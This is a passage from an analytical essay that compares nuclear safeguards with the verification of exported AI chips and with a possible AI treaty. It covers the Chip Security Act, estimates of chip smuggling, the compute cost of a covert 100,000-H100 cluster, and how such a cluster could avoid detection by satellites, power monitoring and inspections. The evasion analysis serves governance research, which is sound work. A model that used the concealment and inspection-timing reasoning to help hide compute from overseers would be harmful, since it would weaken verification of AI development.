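If 50,000 of 136,000 chips were missing, inspectors who checked a sample of only 10 would find at least one missing about 99 percent of the time. If only 1 percent were missing, they would need to check about 300 for a 95 percent chance. Inspectors would find it harder to get in without giving much warning and to make sure that the same servers don't appear at two sites on different days.

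Neither method shows what a chip is doing. A rented chip in Malaysia would respond on time and be in its rack during inspections even if a Chinese company were using it without a license. Detecting this misuse would require access to the data center's customer records or a way to check what the chips had computed.

Nvidia began building tracking into its sales before Congress required it. On 30 November 2026 it announced that customers outside the United States whose main business is renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits.

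### The Chip Security Act

Congress had not passed the Chip Security Act by 4 December 2026, but it was close. The bill, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. Leaders in both chambers had agreed to include it in the annual defense bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The last approval they needed was from Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays a 3 December Politico report that he now supported the chip measures. The final text had not yet appeared.

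The same package contains the MATCH Act and the AI Overwatch Act. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation for at least 18 months, and would restrict remote access.

The chip industry has been inconsistent about whether tracking is feasible. In March 2026 its trade association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But representatives of Nvidia, a member of the association, privately told Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsors the bill, that the company could meet them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) takes this from an interview Foster gave to MIT Technology Review. He said Nvidia had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

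The Commerce Department would largely determine how strict the system is. The version that a House committee approved in March lets the department choose among several kinds of check, including signals from the chip and "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Newsroom America reports that a company's own attestation could also be enough. Such an attestation would be little more than the kind of promise Canada and the United States accepted for CIRUS.

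*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so an owner could prepare for them. The objection is sound, although Rehman disclaims any legal expertise. Iraq, for example, planned to remove its reactor fuel between two scheduled inspections. The committee's version of the bill gives the department up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the first requirements, and requires only methods that are feasible on the day of enactment.

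## What the nuclear record predicts for covert AI programs

A covert AI program is state-backed AI development that a government hides from other states, in breach of export conditions or an agreement. None is publicly known. Governments have not yet agreed on any international limit on AI training, so for now a covert program could breach only export conditions. The nuclear cases suggest four predictions about where such a program would get its computing power:

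- Chips that outsiders closely check will seldom be the main source.
- Chips exported without inspection will leak to forbidden users.
- As checks tighten, effort will shift to domestic chips, stolen designs and rented computing.
- A determined government may end inspections and seize the chips it has declared.

The evidence for these predictions is thin because it comes from only fourteen countries. News of chip smuggling also came out before the predictions did, so a match between the two is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

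### Chips under close inspection

Five countries have built nuclear weapons outside the NPT's recognized group, and none is known to have made its first ones from supplied material that inspectors were checking. There is almost no evidence on whether the same will be true of chips, because nobody has yet inspected exported chips on a regular schedule. Nvidia's audit of Megaspeed came closest, but Nvidia was also the seller of the chips.

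The prediction will probably be less accurate for chips. A government with an inspected reactor had to remove the fuel and separate the plutonium in another plant before it could make a weapon, whereas a chip in a declared data center is ready to use. The data center's owner could run a forbidden training job for a month without moving any chips, so an inspector who counted them would find none missing.

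The prediction should therefore hold only where inspectors also check what the chips are computing. If they check only where the chips are, a government might as well use its declared chips for a covert program first.

### Whether smuggling counts against safeguards

Chips exported without inspection have certainly been smuggled. Most of them came with little more than a legal duty not to pass them on, which resembles the promise India gave for CIRUS. The smuggling is strong evidence against relying on promises, but it provides little evidence about whether export conditions would work if they were backed by regular inspection.

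This defense would be impossible to disprove if every failure could be labeled "uninspected" after the fact, so it would be better to define "inspected" now. A chip could count as inspected if someone independent of its owner had a right of access, had confirmed its serial number since installation, and was due to check again. Hardly any of the smuggled chips would qualify. If the audits in the Chip Security Act meet that standard and large numbers of chips still disappear unnoticed, that will be evidence against safeguards.

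The chip cases also differ from the nuclear ones in that most known buyers were commercial. They support the prediction that uninspected chips are diverted, but not the claim that a secret state program has received them.

### Rented computing, domestic chips and copied models

Chinese companies already use all the other routes. It is hard to say how much of this is displacement, because China would probably have built a chip industry anyway.

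A better test will come in February 2027, when the new American rule on remote access starts to apply to data centers that already serve Chinese customers. If the nuclear pattern holds, Chinese developers will rent less from large foreign sites in 2027 and use more smuggled chips, domestic chips or rentals below the rule's threshold. If they instead end up with less computing power, displacement is weaker for chips than it was for reactors.

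Stolen designs may matter more in AI than they did in the nuclear cases. Khan's centrifuge drawings gave Pakistan about nine years of work. A thief who copies a trained AI model has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it, which can be far fewer than training required.

Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, is a milder form of copying. The Next Web reported in September 2026 that three US security agencies had accused six Chinese AI companies of doing this on an "industrial scale". Distillation is common and not itself illegal, and the six companies are commercial developers. But a covert program could use the same method, and an inspector counting chips would not detect it.

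### Ending inspections and keeping the chips

Iraq planned to seize its inspected fuel between inspectors' visits, and North Korea expelled them. No government has accepted regular international inspection of its AI chips, so neither case has an AI equivalent yet.

A government that did so would need very little time. Iraq spent more than three months building a plant to extract its uranium, and North Korea took about half a year to reprocess its fuel rods, but a data center needs no conversion. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could finish a very large training run in about a month. If inspectors came every six months, as they did in Iraq, the cluster could complete six runs between visits.

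Agreements also expire or collapse. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) makes this point about the START treaties, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons for decades until the last one lapsed in 2026. The post introduces Plan A, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China agree to inspect each other's data centers. The post's author contributed some of the scenario's text.

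Plan A is meant to limit what a government would keep if the deal broke down. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips. Each could also build its new data centers in third countries, where the other could destroy them without starting a world war. Similarly, Russia takes back used fuel from Bushehr, which leaves Iran with less to seize.

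Both ideas have problems. A government would be reluctant to let a rival switch off computers its economy depended on, and a hacker might find and use the switch first. Data centers abroad are vulnerable to the host government and its enemies. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon facilities in the Middle East in March 2026.

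Expiring licenses would be less drastic. A chip could stop working unless the supplier renewed its license, much as a reactor stops without fresh fuel. The supplier would then keep some of the influence that the United States had over Taiwan, at least until the chip's owner found a way to bypass the license check.

### How well the comparison holds

The most obvious difference between nuclear and AI programs is radiation. Baker pointed out in 2023 that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are fairly rare and radioactive. Two particles were enough to expose South Korea's experiments 15 years later, but a finished training run leaves no such trace on the building where it took place.

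The Soviet bomb test of 1949 also left detectable evidence. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes how British and American weather aircraft collected radioactive samples on paper filters in the following days and weeks. It predicts no equivalent evidence when a country first deploys an AI far more capable than people.

Chips are also far more numerous than reactors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, and that the total had tripled in a year.

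More fundamentally, AI has no fixed significant quantity. The amount of plutonium in a bomb depends on physics and changes slowly, but better algorithms keep reducing the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Four would ban training above limits that range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a thousandfold difference.

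Advanced chips are much harder to make in secret than enriched uranium. The centrifuge plant Kemp describes would fit in a school cafeteria. An advanced chip requires lithography machines from ASML and memory from one of the only three companies that make it, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could build a covert factory for leading AI chips today, and expect this to remain true for some years.

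Chips have two more advantages for inspectors. They are whole objects with serial numbers, so inspectors can count them like fuel assemblies, without the measurement errors that hid kilograms of plutonium at Tokai. They also go out of date, while plutonium keeps for thousands of years. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) reports that performance per watt improves by a factor of about 1.6 a year. At that rate, a cluster hidden for five years would use about ten times as much electricity as a new one doing the same work.

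The nuclear comparison works better for an agreement meant to stop a rival from pulling ahead than for one meant to keep a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands. According to the UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), the computing power used to train leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. That growth makes it harder to keep up with the leaders in secret, even as any fixed level of ability becomes easier to reach covertly.

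### An illustration with 100,000 chips

Suppose a government secretly assembles 100,000 H100s. Each can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and in practice a training run might use 40 percent of that. The time needed for 10^26 operations is:

10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Epoch AI also projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In a month, the hypothetical cluster could therefore do as much computing as was used to train any known model before Grok-3, but it would be well behind the leaders of late 2026.

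The table compares the cluster with some estimates of real computing power. The figure for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the smuggling figures through 2025 are also from Epoch AI.

| | H100-equivalents | The cluster as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Sold worldwide by the end of 2025 | about 20 million | 0.5% |
| Used by OpenAI in December 2025 | 1.74 million | 6% |
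| Smuggled into China through 2025, high estimate | 1.6 million | 6% |
| The same, middle estimate | 660,000 | 15% |
| The same, low estimate | 290,000 | 34% |
| Smuggled into China in 2024, CNAS middle estimate | 103,000 | 97% |

A system that tracked 99 percent of the chips sold by the end of 2025 would still miss enough chips to build two such clusters. The middle estimate of smuggling implies enough smuggled chips for more than six. Epoch AI expected the world's stock of chips to roughly triple again in 2026, which would reduce one cluster's share of that stock to under 0.2 percent.

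The calculation understates some of the difficulties of a covert program. The smuggled chips are spread among many buyers, and someone would have to gather them or link them over long distances. A secret program that couldn't copy other people's methods would also need computing power for experiments as well as for the training run. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments and other research rather than final training runs.

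### Finding a hidden data center

Scher and Thiergart calculate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts. That load would be hard to hide on a public power grid, but a government might generate the electricity itself. They note that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts.

Satellites can spot large data centers mainly because of their cooling equipment. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A data center with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square meters and needs a whole array of towers or other large cooling plant, so it looks odd from above. Koopmanschap and Barten show how this clue disappears at smaller sizes:

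| H100-equivalents | Power | Visible cooling | Chance of finding it if nobody is hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 10 MW | Large towers or chillers on a small building | Good |
| 1,000 | about 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | Much lower |
| 100 | about 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; fits in a 12-meter container | Very low |

The 10-megawatt cutoff comes from an image classifier that the researcher Joshua Clymer built. It recognized every data center above that size in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. This is a single analysis of sites that nobody had tried to disguise, and intelligence agencies may do better. Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a government actively hiding a site could keep a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents secret, though they think the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

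Records are more useful than pictures for tracking AI chips. By Koopmanschap and Barten's count, Epoch AI located facilities holding only 15 percent of the world's AI chips, in a search limited to large sites, but traced about 78 percent to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace much of the rest too, leaving something like a million chips without a known owner, enough for ten of the clusters in the illustration. Epoch AI also told 404 Media, for *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, that many sites under 100 megawatts could together hold significant computing power.

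In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp, Marks and colleagues (2025) add that data centers need many specialized parts besides chips, so the suppliers of those parts could help reveal a secret site. They doubt that inspections and imagery would find a well-guarded underwater site or a training run spread over many small sites.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the underlying estimate, which assumes a competent Chinese effort that began diverting chips a year before a deal, and competent American enforcement. Under those conditions, China could acquire an estimated 0.1 to 1.4 percent (80 percent range) of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. That would be 20,000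 to 280,000 H100-equivalents, based on the stock at the end of 2025.

The estimate looks optimistic compared with the smuggling figures. Epoch AI's middle estimate of smuggling equals about 3.3 percent of all computing power sold by the end of 2025, and even its low estimate is about 1.5 percent. The comparison isn't exact, because the United States has evidence about some of those chips, and China might declare many of them if it joined an agreement. But the AI Futures Project also assumes much better enforcement than the United States has managed so far, and it acknowledges that its members disagreed about covert projects.

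People may be more likely than satellites to reveal a secret program. Chang Hsien-yi in Taiwan, Hussein Kamel in Iraq and Mordechai Vanunu in Israel all exposed work that inspectors or official visitors had missed. Scher and Thiergart recommend using spies, whistleblowers and interviews to detect secret AI programs. But a small data center employs few people who could expose it, and a program that uses AI to do much of its research might need even fewer.

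Better algorithms would weaken all of these methods. If the number of chips needed for a given result fell by a factor of three each year, a job that takes 100,000 H100s today would take about 11,000 in two years, close to the limit of what satellites can detect, and about 1,200 in four. Some researchers have therefore looked at restricting the research itself. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check compliance with such limits, including ways to find covert projects and to monitor declared organizations. Both would intrude on researchers far more than counting chips does.

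### What researchers conclude about AI treaties

In an early and fairly hopeful 2023 report, Baker argued that the main foreseeable difficulties of checking AI hardware could be reduced to a level that governments had already managed in nuclear arms control, but only if engineers first developed affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing secrets and governments first set up an incomplete system that they could expand quickly later. He roughly estimated that inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less.

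Harack, Trager and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from harsher assumptions in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025). They assumed that developers could spread training across many small data centers with little loss, and that algorithms might improve rapidly. They judged that governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. That would require installing special monitoring hardware and building a data center that both sides trusted to run checks on confidential data.

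Harack and colleagues also considered agreements to share AI chips, which resemble the old reactor sales. They rated such agreements verifiable now if the seller is willing to accept some risk of misuse, and they did not expect five years of work to change that rating. They thought satellites and spies could show another country's investment in chips and electricity but could not reliably show what it was computing.

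*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) makes a more detailed comparison with the IAEA, examining 24 of the agency's tools for use in AI. Of the three it discusses at length, it rates a shared database of public information as highly feasible, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission. It gives voluntary reporting by AI companies a medium feasibility rating. An itemized inventory of the hardware in each data center, the tool closest to nuclear accounting, rates low because no international body has the power to demand one.

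That last rating may already be too pessimistic for exported chips. The Chip Security Act could require something like an inventory as a condition of sale, without a treaty, much as suppliers' demands led to the first nuclear inspections.

Many commentators reject the idea of an "IAEA for AI". Krawec, who takes no side, mentions Michael Horowitz among them and says the critics usually point to differences in the technology, in enforcement or in the role of governments. All three objections have some force. Computation is harder to verify than nuclear material, the UN Security Council would be no quicker to act on AI than it was on Iran, and private companies own most of the chips. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

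That concentration partly answers the critics, though, because five owners are easier to regulate than five thousand. The critics' objections also apply more strongly to a global AI regulator than to inspectors who confirm where exported chips are.

Governments will have to make a political judgment about how much hidden computing power to tolerate, whatever inspection system they use. War on the Rocks draws this lesson from the nuclear test-ban talks of 1963, in which each side's figures reflected a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept. The resulting treaty left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify. An AI agreement might similarly cover only very large training runs.

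### What export checks could add to an agreement

Checks on exported chips resemble item-specific safeguards because they follow the goods. An agreement that covered every advanced chip in a country would be closer to comprehensive safeguards. Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of such an agreement into making sure that monitored chips are used within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding the chips that are already outside it. They think improvements in algorithms will make the search for hidden chips ineffective well before the other two tasks.

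Exporters can narrow that search by keeping good records now. Inspectors could test North Korea's first declaration by dating dust, but with chips they would depend largely on sales and delivery records. If the world's stock of chips kept tripling every year and sellers tracked every new one, the older, untracked chips would be only a ninth of the total after two years. But the number of hidden chips would not fall, and better algorithms would let their owner do more with them.

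Export checks would miss chips that a country makes for itself. By the end of 2025, Chinese-designed chips may have supplied enough computing power for up to nine of the clusters in the illustration. An agreement would need inspectors at Chinese chip factories, as the NPT brought inspectors to the plants North Korea had built itself.

Suppliers might extend their reach a little by attaching conditions to the machines and memory that those factories import. France's terms for its reprocessing plant in Pakistan also covered any plant that Pakistan built using the same process. A seller of lithography machines could similarly ask for a record of the chips made with them. But a supplier can attach conditions only to goods it is willing to sell, and the United States has mostly withheld this equipment from China.

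Reciprocity would be a harder problem. An American check on exported chips applies only to the importing country. Israel and Pakistan both objected to inspections that other countries escaped, and China would very likely ask to inspect American data centers in return. Under Plan A, each side sends auditors to the other. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* puts the initial cost of the monitoring hardware in the single-digit billions of dollars, with perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent added to the cost of each new data center.

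Baker observed that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones. Export checks could be a similar start, because they would give inspectors practice and show companies that an inventory doesn't have to expose their secrets. To become part of an agreement, the checks would eventually have to cover American chips too and report to someone besides the US Commerce Department.
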